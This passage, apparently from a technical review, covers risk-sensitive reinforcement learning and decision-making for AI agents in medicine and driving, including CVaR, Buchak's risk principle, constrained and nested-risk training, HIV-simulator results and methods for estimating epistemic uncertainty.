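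For 10,000 patients, A causes exactly 20,000 units of harm. B causes 180 severe reactions on average, or 18,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 1,330 units. The chance that B does more harm in total is about 6%. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of B's total is about 2.1 units per patient, compared with 36 for a single patient, but this is still slightly worse than A's 2 units. With 100,000 patients, B's CVaR falls to about 1.9 units per patient, and the chance that B does more harm is about one in a million. A regulator who applies α = 0.05 to the total would therefore pick A for 10,000 patients and B for 100,000.

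Thoma gives a similar example for a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane, to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. She concludes that an agent acting for a regulator should be risk-neutral in each decision.

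In this disagreement, each user's odds stay the same whatever other users choose, so a risk-averse user has no reason to welcome the regulator's setting. This differs from the familiar case in which a common rule would make everyone better off. Thoma also rejects the idea that an agent can represent both the user and the regulator, because someone has to decide how to frame the problem before anyone can solve it. If designers side with the user, total harm will almost certainly be higher. If they side with the regulator, they impose choices that people used to make for themselves, and users have to live with outcomes they would not have risked.

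The total harm is predictable because some patients' good luck offsets others' bad luck, but this doesn't help the patients who are harmed. Under B, about 180 of the 10,000 patients have severe reactions so that the other 9,820 can avoid 2 units each. Thoma deliberately sets aside how fairly a policy distributes risk, but a regulator has to consider it.

The argument also assumes that the gambles are independent and the odds are correct. Suppose there is an 80% chance that B's true reaction rate is 1.5% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. The average is still 1.8%, but now there is a 1 in 5 chance that 10,000 patients will suffer about 30,000 units of harm, and treating more patients doesn't reduce that chance. A software fault shared by every car in a fleet has the same effect. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that chance variation averages out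 when an agent runs a policy many times, so it is natural in such cases to guard only against errors in the model. Thoma's case for risk neutrality, which is strong when the odds are known, is therefore much weaker when they are uncertain.

### Choosing for another person

If the agent does act for the individual, it may not know how cautious that person is. Lara Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) argues for a cautious default. She imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for your acquaintance, because you shouldn't expose him to a risk he might not take. Her Risk Principle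 is to use the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason".

Buchak contrasts taking a risk for someone else with buying them ice cream. If most people prefer chocolate, that is a reason to buy it, but if most people would take a risk, that is not a strong enough reason to take it for someone who might be in a sizable minority who wouldn't. On this view, a survey showing that most patients prefer B would not justify making B the default.

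How much caution this requires depends on what counts as reasonable. In Buchak's theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r(p) of the probability p of getting at least that improvement. An agent that goes by the average has r(p) = p, while one with r(p) = p² is risk-averse. Under B, a patient has a 0.982 chance of avoiding 100 units of harm. The risk-averse agent squares this to get a weight of 0.964, so it counts B as about 3.6 units of harm and picks A. CVaR fits the same scheme, with r(p) = 0 whenever p is 1 − α or less.

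*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) quotes Buchak's later suggestion that caring about the worse half of outcomes five times as much as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. CVaR gives the halves these relative weights at α = 0.6. At that level B scores 3, so the agent still picks A, but it would accept B if the reaction rate were below 1.2%. At α = 0.05, the rate would have to be below 0.1%. Buchak's limit is only rough, but it suggests that her argument supports much less caution than α = 0.05 when the agent considers only CVaR.

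One objection is that the cautious default needs more justification. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, notes that Buchak's 2017 article doesn't explain why people can fault a decision-maker for too much risk but not for too much caution. Buchak later argued that choosing for someone is like distributing benefits among that person's possible future selves, and that the worst-off selves deserve priority. The survey points out that this would seem to justify caution even when the person is known to want the risk. It also cites Hecht's argument that a risky choice can be permissible if it offers someone a chance at a minimally decent life. The cautious default may therefore be wrong for a patient whose safe options all lead to severe disability.

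Another objection arises when the default is extended to groups. Suppose all 10,000 patients have the attitude r(p) = p². Each of them prefers A, because B counts as 3.6 units of harm. But if a regulator applies the same r to the total, B counts as about 18,750 units, against 20,000 for A, so the regulator picks B. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's approach conflicts with what everyone wants in this way, and can also recommend choices guaranteed to produce worse distributions. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes favours assessing the gamble for each person first and then combining the results. That method selects A here, but he shows that it can rank one gamble above another when both are certain to produce equally good outcomes overall. The moral proxy problem therefore arises again even if everyone accepts the cautious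 default. Buchak (2026) has since presented her principle as a schema that can be completed in several ways.

### What people may accept and what they may impose

A patient who understands the odds can accept B, since the patient will bear the harm if it goes badly. Buchak's principle supports deferring to that choice, though she leaves open whether the justification is the patient's consent or knowledge of what the patient wants. If knowledge is enough, a learning agent could infer from a patient's records that they tolerate risk and give them B, but if consent is required, it has to ask them first.

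Deference is also controversial. The 2022 survey cites Bovens, who thinks a decision-maker may reasonably be more cautious than the patient, because the decision-maker is responsible for what happens. The survey suggests that whether to defer depends on what a risk attitude is. If a patient's caution is only a way of pursuing good health, a doctor who gives B has served the patient's ends if there is no reaction. If the patient values safety for its own sake, the doctor has deprived the patient of something even if there is no reaction.

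The owner of a robot can't consent for bystanders. In Thoma's lane example, the car's passenger is safe either way, and the people at risk are strangers. Thoma points out that overriding a person's choice is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. This answers some writers who defend adjustable ethics settings because they think a mandatory setting would be paternalistic. An owner might reasonably set α = 1 for delays and scratches to the robot, but should not be able to use that setting for collisions with pedestrians.

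Even with a cautious default for bystanders, a designer must decide which bystanders to protect. Changing lanes would make the pedestrian safer but put the people in the other car at greater risk. Buchak's principle applies to choices for one person, so the designer needs a further principle for weighing one bystander's risk against another's.

### Asking people

One way to find a person's α is to offer them hypothetical gambles. In the standard gamble, a method from health economics, a researcher asks someone to choose between living in a given state of health for certain and taking a treatment that brings either full health or death. The researcher varies the odds until the person finds the two options equally good.

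A researcher could adapt this to a dosing agent by asking a patient to choose between A and versions of B with lower and lower reaction rates. If the patient is indifferent between A and B at a reaction rate of p, then 100p/α = 2, so α = 50p. A patient who switches to B at 1% has an α of 0.5, and one who switches at 0.1% has an α of 0.05.

This calculation assumes that the patient considers a severe reaction 50 times as bad as the harm from A. A patient who switches at 0.5% might have an α of 0.25, or might go by the average harm and consider the reaction 200 times as bad. The researcher therefore has to measure how bad each outcome is without using gambles, such as by asking how many years of life someone would give up to be healthy. The standard gamble can't measure both how bad an outcome is and how cautious the patient is, because, as the 2022 survey notes, it gives a valid measure of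 quality of life only if people are risk-neutral.

People may also overweight small probabilities, which Buchak describes as a standard assumption. Suppose a patient goes by the average but treats a 0.5% chance as if it were 2%. This patient also switches at 0.5%, and the agent would wrongly adopt an α of 0.25. The agent couldn't detect the mistake from the patient's choices alone, because Buchak's theory has the same mathematical form as an earlier one by John Quiggin in which the weights represent mistaken beliefs. A researcher could explain the odds as counts, such as 5 patients in 1,000, and let patients revise their answers. The number of gambles the question covers also matters. Thoma notes that people very commonly refuse a single gamble but accept a long series of the same one.

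### Inferring caution from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions. Most versions assume that people minimise average cost, so they can mistake caution for a different goal. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, instead assume that a person minimises some unknown coherent risk measure. Their method estimates the set of plausible distributions that defines this measure. Each action rules out any sets under which the person would have acted differently. The estimated measure can describe attitudes to risk that no single α would fit.

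*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends the method so that it can infer a person's costs as well as their risk measure. Ten people in a driving simulator tried to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With a minute of data from each participant, the method reproduced driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It also predicted participants' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible.

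This is good evidence that people's caution shows in how they drive and that a model can learn it quickly, but weaker evidence about how cautious a robot should be. The ten participants risked nothing by crashing in a game, so they may have driven more boldly than they would on a road. The model also assumes that drivers know what the lead car might do but not how likely each manoeuvre is. Some of their caution may therefore come from not knowing the odds, and the estimated set doesn't separate this from the caution they would show if they did know them. An agent that knows the odds and copies the whole set could be more cautious than the driver would want.

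Using a standard formula for risk aversion can also cause errors. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by Rabin showing that, under expected utility, even slight aversion to risk over moderate losses implies unrealistically extreme aversion over large ones. So a designer who fits entropic risk to how people handle minor delays should not use the fitted measure for crashes.

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods*, build on models of human decision-making from behavioural psychology. Such models suit a car that has to predict what other drivers will do, including their mistakes. A dosing agent that followed the same model could repeat a patient's misjudgement of small probabilities in every prescription.

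### Fixing the level by rule

A hospital or regulator can also set α directly. Majumdar and Pavone think regulators could conceivably one day require autonomous cars and drones to use "officially-approved" risk measures. Rules are more practical for artificial agents than for people because, as Thoma observes, a human driver in an emergency has little time to follow guidelines, whereas designers have time to think and must make their choice explicit. Publishing the level also lets bystanders examine and challenge it.

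But a rule of α = 0.05 leads to A if the agent applies it to each patient, and to B if it applies it to the total harm across 100,000 patients. The rule therefore has to specify how to measure harm, whose harm to add together, and over what period. A uniform α also overrides patients who would knowingly choose a different level. A regulator could avoid this by fixing α for harm to bystanders and setting only a default for patients. Patients able to decide could change the default, and a hospital would use it for someone unconscious.

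## Training an agent to heed bad outcomes over many steps

After choosing a risk measure and a value of α, a designer still has to produce a policy that accounts for risk as they specify. For a single choice between treatments A and B, this takes simple arithmetic. It is harder over a course of treatment, because the harm that follows today's dose depends on doses the agent has yet to choose. The agent also isn't given the probabilities, so it has to learn from experience how large the total harm could be and how its actions change that.

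### Learning the distribution of costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts only the expected future cost of each action in each state, while distributional reinforcement learning predicts the cost's whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a neural network with 50 outputs for each state and action. The first output estimates the cost that 1% of outcomes stay at or below, the second does so for 3%, and so on up to 99%.

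The network can learn from single steps. When the agent takes an action, it incurs a cost c and arrives in a new state, for which the network already has 50 estimates. Multiplying each estimate by γ and adding c gives a target y for the old state. The quantile loss then uses these targets to correct the old state's estimates. If q estimates the cost that a share τ of outcomes does not exceed, the loss is τ(y − q) when the target is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. At τ = 0.9, each target above q raises the estimate with a weight of 0.9, and each target below lowers it with a weight of 0.1. These effects balance when exactly 10% of the targets are above q.

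At α = 0.1, CVaR is then just the average of the five highest of the 50 numbers. A second network, the actor, picks the actions. Training adjusts the actor to favour actions for which the first network, the critic, predicts a lower CVaR.

For treatment B, with its 2% chance of 100 units of harm, a perfectly trained critic would output 49 zeros and one 100. The CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 100/5 = 20, which is correct. But if severe reactions occurred in only 0.5% of patients, all 50 numbers would be zero and so would the CVaR, although its true value is 5. A critic with 50 outputs can't represent a disaster with a probability below 1%.

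An agent can also learn without a critic by using policy gradient, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes as the most popular way to optimise CVaR. The agent runs N episodes, sorts them by total cost and keeps the worst αN. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's cost exceeds the cut-off.

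### Caps on harm and sets of models

Minimising CVaR requires a single total in which benefits offset harms. Constrained training keeps them apart. It maximises the expected reward E[R] on condition that the expected harm E[C] is at most a limit d. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, which trains the agent on R − λC and keeps adjusting the multiplier λ:

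λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured harm − d)),

where η is a small step size. If harm exceeds the limit, λ rises and the agent gives harm more weight. If harm is below the limit, λ falls. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the limit.

Suppose a strong drug brings 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm, a mild drug brings 6 and 1, and the limit on average harm is 2.5. The agent scores each drug as its benefit minus λ times its harm. At λ = 1 the strong drug scores 6 and the mild one 5, so the agent gives the strong drug, exceeds the limit and raises λ. Once λ passes 4/3, the mild drug scores higher, so harm drops to 1 and λ starts to fall again. The best policy within the limit gives each drug to half the patients at random, for an average benefit of 8 and an average harm of 2.5. Half the patients still get a drug whose harm exceeds the limit.

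A cap on expected harm also treats A and B alike, since both average 2 units. By contrast, a CVaR cap of 10 at α = 0.05 allows A but rules out B, whose CVaR is 40. The multiplier works as before, but the agent must also estimate the tail of the harm distribution.

Constrained agents often break their limits in practice. Feng's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, argues that this happens because they pursue the highest possible reward in each update. That reward usually lies at the limit, where a small error in the measured harm can push the policy over it. Feng's algorithm includes the risk of a violation in each update and becomes more cautious when one is likely. In the best case, it reduced violations by 99% compared with leading methods, at similar task performance. Feng's explanation fits the drug example, where λ keeps swinging above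 and below 4/3.

Robust training addresses errors in the agent's model of the world. The designer specifies a set 𝒫 of possible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them:

min over π of max over p in 𝒫 of E_{π,p}[Z].

*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) notes that designers often build the set from confidence regions around estimated probabilities. If 50 patients take B without a severe reaction, the 95% upper confidence limit on the reaction rate is about 5.8%. A robust agent therefore plans for 5.8 units of harm and picks A. After 100,000 patients with a 2% rate, the limit would be about 2.1%. Unlike the set behind CVaR, this set shrinks as data accumulate.

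| Training aim | Guards against | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest CVaR | high costs in the worst share α of outcomes | an estimate of the tail |
| Cap on expected harm | too much harm on average | a separate measure of harm and a limit |
| Cap on CVaR of harm | too much harm in the worst share α | all of the above |
| Lowest cost under the worst model | errors in the model, within the set | a set wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to permit action |

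A designer can combine these aims, for instance by having an agent maximise benefit while keeping the CVaR of harm within a cap under every model in a set. Each addition introduces its own estimates and errors.

### Static and nested risk

An agent that minimises CVaR over many steps can use static or nested risk. Static risk applies CVaR once, to the total cost as viewed from the start. Nested risk applies CVaR at every step to the risk calculated for the next step, working backwards from the end.

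Suppose a fair coin decides whether trouble arises. Without trouble, the cost is 0. If trouble arises, the agent can accept a sure cost of 0.6 or take a gamble with equal chances of costing 0 or 1. Let α be 0.5, so that CVaR is the average of the worse half of outcomes.

| Plan for trouble | Static CVaR at the start | CVaR once in trouble | Nested CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
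| Sure cost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At the start, the gamble plan has a 25% chance of costing 1 and otherwise costs 0. The worse half of its outcomes therefore has an average cost of 0.5, and the static plan is to gamble. But once trouble has arisen, every outcome in the worse half of the gamble costs 1, so an agent that recalculates CVaR at the same α switches to the sure cost.

This reversal is a failure of time consistency. Majumdar and Pavone define this property roughly as the requirement that if one option is no riskier than another in every state the agent may be in tomorrow, it should be no riskier today. They also want decisions to ignore events that can no longer happen, and the static plan violates this too. If the trouble-free branch cost 0.7 instead of 0, the static CVaR would be 0.85 for the plan to gamble and 0.7 for the plan to take the sure cost, so the agent would choose the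 sure cost. Its plan for what to do in trouble would therefore depend on the cost of a branch it could no longer reach once in trouble.

Nested risk removes the reversal. In trouble, the gamble is rated at 1 and the sure cost at 0.6. Trouble is the worse half of the coin toss, so the two plans have the same ratings at the start. The agent therefore plans to take the sure cost, and does so if it ends up in trouble. But the gamble plan's rating of 1 is its worst case, which has only a 25% chance of happening. *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, a 2021 paper on human choice, gives a starker example, in which an agent using nested CVaR at α = 0.1 accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

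The adversary in Chow and colleagues' result, which makes bad steps more likely, explains why the caution grows. Under static CVaR, it can multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/α, but under nested CVaR it can multiply the probability of each step by up to that much. At α = 0.05, it can therefore multiply the probability of a ten-step path by up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

Raising α at each step doesn't reproduce the static measure. Over 50 steps, a per-step α of 0.955 limits the total distortion to a factor of 10, as a static α of 0.1 does. But the adversary can make any outcome of a single step only about 5% more likely, so the agent is almost risk-neutral about a catastrophe that depends on one step.

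Another solution is to keep the static plan and let α change along the way. In the example, trouble makes up the entire worse half of outcomes, so once in trouble the agent should weigh all outcomes equally by setting α to 1. It then compares averages, 0.5 and 0.6, and takes the gamble as planned. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls this the precommitted approach. In a longer problem, the right α depends on the losses so far. The result is uncomfortable because a patient already doing badly gets a risk-neutral doctor. The plan protects the patient against risk as judged at the start of treatment, and the patient may judge that risk differently later.

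Many distributional agents use neither method. In each state, they compute the CVaR of the remaining cost for each action at the same α and choose the action with the lowest value, as the agent in trouble did. Moghimi and Ku call this iterative risk and cite earlier work showing that it does not necessarily optimise either the static or the nested measure. In the example, the agent ends up with a static CVaR of 0.6 when 0.5 was available.

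Researchers disagree about which measure suits dangerous tasks. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, favour nested CVaR where catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage, as with an unmanned helicopter whose controls may fail at any moment near workers. They consider static CVaR better suited to finance, where a bad situation costs more but isn't fatal. Moghimi and Ku prefer static risk even for healthcare, because it limits how much bad luck the agent assumes over a whole episode, whereas a fixed risk level at each step can make the agent too conservative. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested risk but concede that it is harder to interpret. A regulator who asks for protection in the worst 5% of treatments, for example, is asking for a static measure.

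Nested risk used to have the advantage of being easier to compute, because its step-by-step form suits standard planning methods when the agent knows the probability of each outcome. Learning it from experience is harder. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) claims to present the first actor-critic method for nested CVaR that learns random policies from stored experience without a model of the environment. According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), papers on reinforcement learning typically use "dynamic" to mean nested, although a dynamic measure need not be nested or time-consistent.

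### A static method and a simulated HIV patient

Moghimi and Ku's method minimises a static spectral measure, which in their HIV experiments gives 40% of the weight to the expected cost and 60% to the CVaR at α = 0.1.

The method rests on the formula that finds CVaR by trying different cut-offs. Once the cut-off is fixed, minimising the measure is the same as minimising the average of a function h of the total cost. With the weights above, h rises by 0.4 for each unit of cost below the cut-off and by 0.4 + 0.6/0.1 = 6.4 for each unit above it, so a unit of cost beyond the cut-off counts 16 times as much. Training alternates between two steps:

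1. The critic estimates the quantiles of the total cost from the start of an episode, and these determine h.
2. With h fixed, the critic and the actor train for 500 time-steps to lower the average of h, and then step 1 repeats.

The agent's state also includes the cost so far and the current discount, so it can apply h to the total at any point in the episode and adjust its attitude to risk as the static plan requires. Two critics make separate predictions, and training uses the more pessimistic one because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions the agent has rarely tried.

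Moghimi and Ku prove that repeating the two steps never makes the measure worse if step 2 finds the best policy for the current h. They also prove that step 2 can find that policy in problems with finitely many states and actions. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, so the experiments matter more.

Two kinds of agent use the method, one with random policies (AC) and one based on TD3, whose policies are deterministic. Each also has an offline version, which learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and includes a term that keeps the policy close to those decisions. The baselines were risk-neutral algorithms and three that apply a risk measure iteratively: DSAC online, and ORAAC and CODAC offline.

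The HIV simulator describes a patient by six numbers, the concentrations of various cells and of the virus in the blood. Every 20 days, the agent chooses doses of two drugs, which it can give alone or together. An episode lasts 50 decisions, or 1,000 days. The drugs' effectiveness varies randomly from step to step. The agent trains offline on recorded decisions that another agent made while learning, up to the point where that agent reached 40% of expert performance.

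The scores below are based on returns. A random policy scores 0 on average and an expert policy 100. The CVaR column gives the average score in the worst 10% of episodes, and the margins are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Setting | Method | Risk applied | Average | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | TD3-MC | static | 100.3 ± 19.4 | 53.8 ± 10.2 |
| Online | DSAC-iMC | iterative | 87.9 ± 13.9 | 30.8 ± 9.0 |
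| Online | DSAC | none | 81.2 ± 16.7 | 27.7 ± 10.6 |
| Online | AC-MC | static | 55.0 ± 12.2 | 16.2 ± 10.6 |
| Online | AC | none | 48.1 ± 13.2 | 10.8 ± 8.1 |
| Offline | TD3BC-MC | static | 76.0 ± 0.8 | 43.7 ± 1.7 |
| Offline | TD3BC | none | 71.8 ± 1.2 | 37.3 ± 2.4 |
| Offline | IQL | none | 58.4 ± 0.4 | 19.6 ± 1.5 |
| Offline | OAC-MC | static | 52.8 ± 0.6 | 10.3 ± 1.7 |
| Offline | CODAC-iMC | iterative | 49.1 ± 4.0 | 10.9 ± 1.0 |
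| Offline | AWAC | none | 46.7 ± 2.2 | 3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Offline | ORAAC-iMC | iterative | 35.0 ± 12.4 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |

The static TD3 agents had the best average and the best CVaR in both settings. The clearest evidence for the method comes from offline comparisons of the same base algorithm with and without it. Adding the method raised the CVaR score by 6.4 points for TD3BC and by 6.8 for AWAC (which becomes OAC-MC), both well beyond the variation between runs. Online, AC-MC improved on AC by less than the variation between runs.

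The choice of base algorithm mattered more than the treatment of risk. In offline training, plain TD3BC and IQL, which ignore risk, both beat OAC-MC, CODAC and ORAAC in the worst 10% of episodes. TD3 may also account for much of TD3-MC's large lead over the iterative DSAC agent. The same paper's trading simulation compares static and iterative risk more fairly, because its two TD3 agents differed only in how they applied an exponential risk measure. The iterative agent was more conservative and earned less on average.

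The offline pairs do not isolate the effect of caution either, because the risk-averse versions also have a distributional critic and a longer description of the state. These versions improved the average as well as the tail. A more cautious algorithm could not beat one that had already found the best average, so part of the gain probably comes from better training. Another experiment, on investment portfolios, included a version with all the other changes but no weight on CVaR. On the training data, its CVaR score at α = 0.2 was 6.9, compared with 1.2 for plain TD3BC and 28.6 for the best risk-averse version. Most of the gain in that experiment therefore came from weighting CVaR, but the HIV experiments have no equivalent check.

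### Too few bad outcomes to learn from

An agent that trains on the worst 5% of 400 episodes learns from 20 and discards 380. Greenberg and colleagues note that researchers often set α, the fraction of episodes kept, between 0.01 and 0.05, so discarding this much data is normal. A critic also has few examples from which to estimate the highest cost quantiles.

Moghimi and Ku suspect this problem in their own results. In an offline test with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, adding the risk measure to TD3BC lowered the CVaR score at α = 0.2 from 56.6 to 43.4 and the average from 68.3 to 54.2. They suggest that the measure puts the most weight on the quantiles that the critic estimates least accurately, so noise can outweigh the benefit. The result isn't conclusive, because plain TD3BC's scores varied by about 15 points between runs and a two-legged walking robot improved from 69.8 to 81.9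 with the measure. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a risk-averse objective always gives a safer policy.

For nested CVaR, Du and colleagues prove how much rare states can slow learning. Their upper bound on the agent's total shortfall over K episodes grows with √K, and for small α it includes a factor of 1/√w, where w is the smallest nonzero probability of reaching any state under any policy. If w is 1 in 10,000, the factor is 100. No algorithm can avoid this factor, because it also appears in their lower bound. Their algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and the bonus grows as α shrinks. This is sensible in a simulator, but with real patients it would mean seeking out dangerous conditions to learn about them.

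Greenberg and colleagues propose a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes, such as certain hours of the day for a self-driving car, and picks them more often during training. The agent then reweights the episodes to correct for this oversampling. If the sampler could draw episodes straight from the worst 5%, the variance of each learning step would fall by a factor of at least 20, which would make up for the loss from discarding the other 95%. The method requires control over the conditions, so it suits simulators better than hospitals.

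Other remedies use the discarded episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but raises any total cost below the cut-off to the cut-off. This leaves the objective unchanged, because CVaR depends only on how far costs exceed the cut-off, and lets the agent learn from the episodes that went well. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) mixes an ordinary risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so that the agent needs tail data only where the two should differ. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, point out that this works mainly when the two policies agree in most states.

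Luo and Delage's own remedy is to replace part of the CVaR objective with the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. This average equals CVaR, so the aim stays the same, but an agent can learn VaR step by step from all its data. They report that this substantially improves on standard CVaR training and consistently outperforms the other methods they tried, in tasks where one can check whether the agent is avoiding risk.

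### Missing the successes

Training only on the worst episodes can also prevent the agent from discovering what works. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard charges a random fee averaging 32 points. The expected fee is 6.4 points, so the short route is best on average. But in the worst 5% of cases the fee averages about 76 points, so the long route is better for CVaR.

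Standard CVaR training fails to find the long route because it learns only from the worst 5% of episodes (α = 0.05). In those episodes the agent met the guard or never reached the target, so the rare early episode that takes the long route is never among them. In one training run by Greenberg and colleagues, 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and all had the same low score. Every episode in the worst 5% therefore scored exactly at the cut-off. Because training learns from how far scores fall below the cut-off, learning stopped. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst 25% of outcomes are identical and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance that learning resumes within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

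They solve this by starting with α = 1 and lowering it gradually while the sampler keeps supplying difficult conditions. The agent first learns to reach the target, then to do so safely. With both changes, it took the long route in the maze and achieved better averages and CVaR than standard CVaR training in all three test problems. *Return Capping* argues, however, that an agent trained this way may get stuck on the risk-neutral policy if the cautious one is very different.

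A permanent weight on the average is simpler. In Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment, giving the average 20% of the weight instead of none lowered the CVaR score on unseen data only from 33.2 to 30.7 and cut the standard deviation between training runs from 40.6 to 15.9. That trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who will train an agent once and then have to use it.

### Too much caution

Caution that accumulates over many steps can leave an agent doing very little. In Moghimi and Ku's offline test with the walking robot, CODAC, which applies its risk measure iteratively, averaged 5.7, close to a random policy's score. CQL, the risk-neutral algorithm it builds on, scored 77.8. CODAC also did poorly on the HIV task, where Moghimi and Ku suggest that the iterative risk measure and CQL's caution about unfamiliar actions combined to keep the agent away from better states.

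Pessimism about the agent's own future choices has a similar effect. Mahajan and Seymour describe an algorithm that values the next state as a weighted average of the values of its best action (weight 1 − β) and its worst (weight β). An agent with a high β expects that it won't avoid danger later, so it treats even places far from any threat as dangerous and avoids them. Psychologists have used the model to explain persistent avoidance in anxiety disorders.

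A constrained agent may also stop acting because λ has risen too high. In the example with the two drugs, giving no drug scores 0 at any λ, while the mild drug scores 6 − λ. If a run of bad episodes pushes λ above 6, the agent stops treating patients and its recorded harm falls to zero. λ then falls again, but an agent deployed before λ drops back below 6 would withhold a drug that was well within the limit. The designer can reduce this risk by changing λ more slowly or setting a maximum for it. Counting the harm of untreated illness in C would also help, because doing nothing would no longer score as harmless.

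## Recognising what the agent does not know and handing over

Training can teach an agent to weigh the bad outcomes it predicts, but those predictions may be poor for the current patient or room. Suppose an agent has learned the harms of treatment B from thousands of adults, and the next patient is a child. The agent still predicts a distribution of harms, because a neural network returns an output for any input, and that output may not show that the case is new. The agent therefore needs an estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from its own lack of knowledge, and a rule for what to do when the estimate is high.

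### Estimating unfamiliarity

One approach is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten copies of a network with different random starting weights and averages their predictions. On familiar cases, the training data lead all ten towards the same answer. On unfamiliar cases, their answers depend more on the starting weights, so they tend to differ more.

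A common way to split an ensemble's uncertainty uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when the chances are even. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Suppose all ten networks give a patient a 50% chance of reacting badly to a drug. Total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 1 bit, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. For another patient, five networks give 10% and five give 90%. The average is again 50%, so total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are epistemic, and more data could reduce them by showing which five networks are right.

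A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over the sets of weights that could explain the data. The spread of the predictions these weights produce measures epistemic uncertainty. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large networks, so designers approximate it. With dropout, the program repeats a prediction many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. A Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the trained weights and samples alternative weights from it.

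Other methods measure how far a new case lies from the training data. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) includes one based on a case's nearest neighbours. Epistemic uncertainty is high if all of them are far away, and aleatoric uncertainty is high if their labels differ.

Distance is informative only if the network keeps different cases apart. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, describe how a network can map unrelated inputs onto the same internal features, so that a new patient looks just like one in the training data. They found that spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, helped networks preserve distances and improved uncertainty estimates that rely on a single network's features. It made no difference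 to ensembles or dropout.

None of these methods reliably reveals faults caused by the model's design. If all ten networks are too simple to represent how a drug acts in children, they may all give the same wrong answer.

### A worked case in sepsis

Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, applied these ideas to an agent that recommends treatment. Their agent learns N quantiles of the total return, as other distributional agents do, but it also treats the network's weights θ as uncertain. If yᵢ(θ) is the i-th quantile for a given state and action, the two estimates are

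epistemic variance = E over i of { Var over θ of yᵢ(θ) }

aleatoric variance = Var over i of { E over θ of yᵢ(θ) }.

The epistemic formula measures how much each quantile changes between plausible sets of weights, then averages over the quantiles. The aleatoric formula averages each quantile over the weights, then measures how far apart those averages are. Both formulas also work for costs, since reversing the sign leaves a variance unchanged.

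Suppose two sets of weights fit the data equally well. One gives cost quantiles of 0 and 10, and the other gives 4 and 14. Each quantile has a variance of 4 across the two sets, so the epistemic variance is 4. The averaged quantiles are 2 and 12, so the aleatoric variance is 25. Their sum, 29, is the variance of all four numbers.

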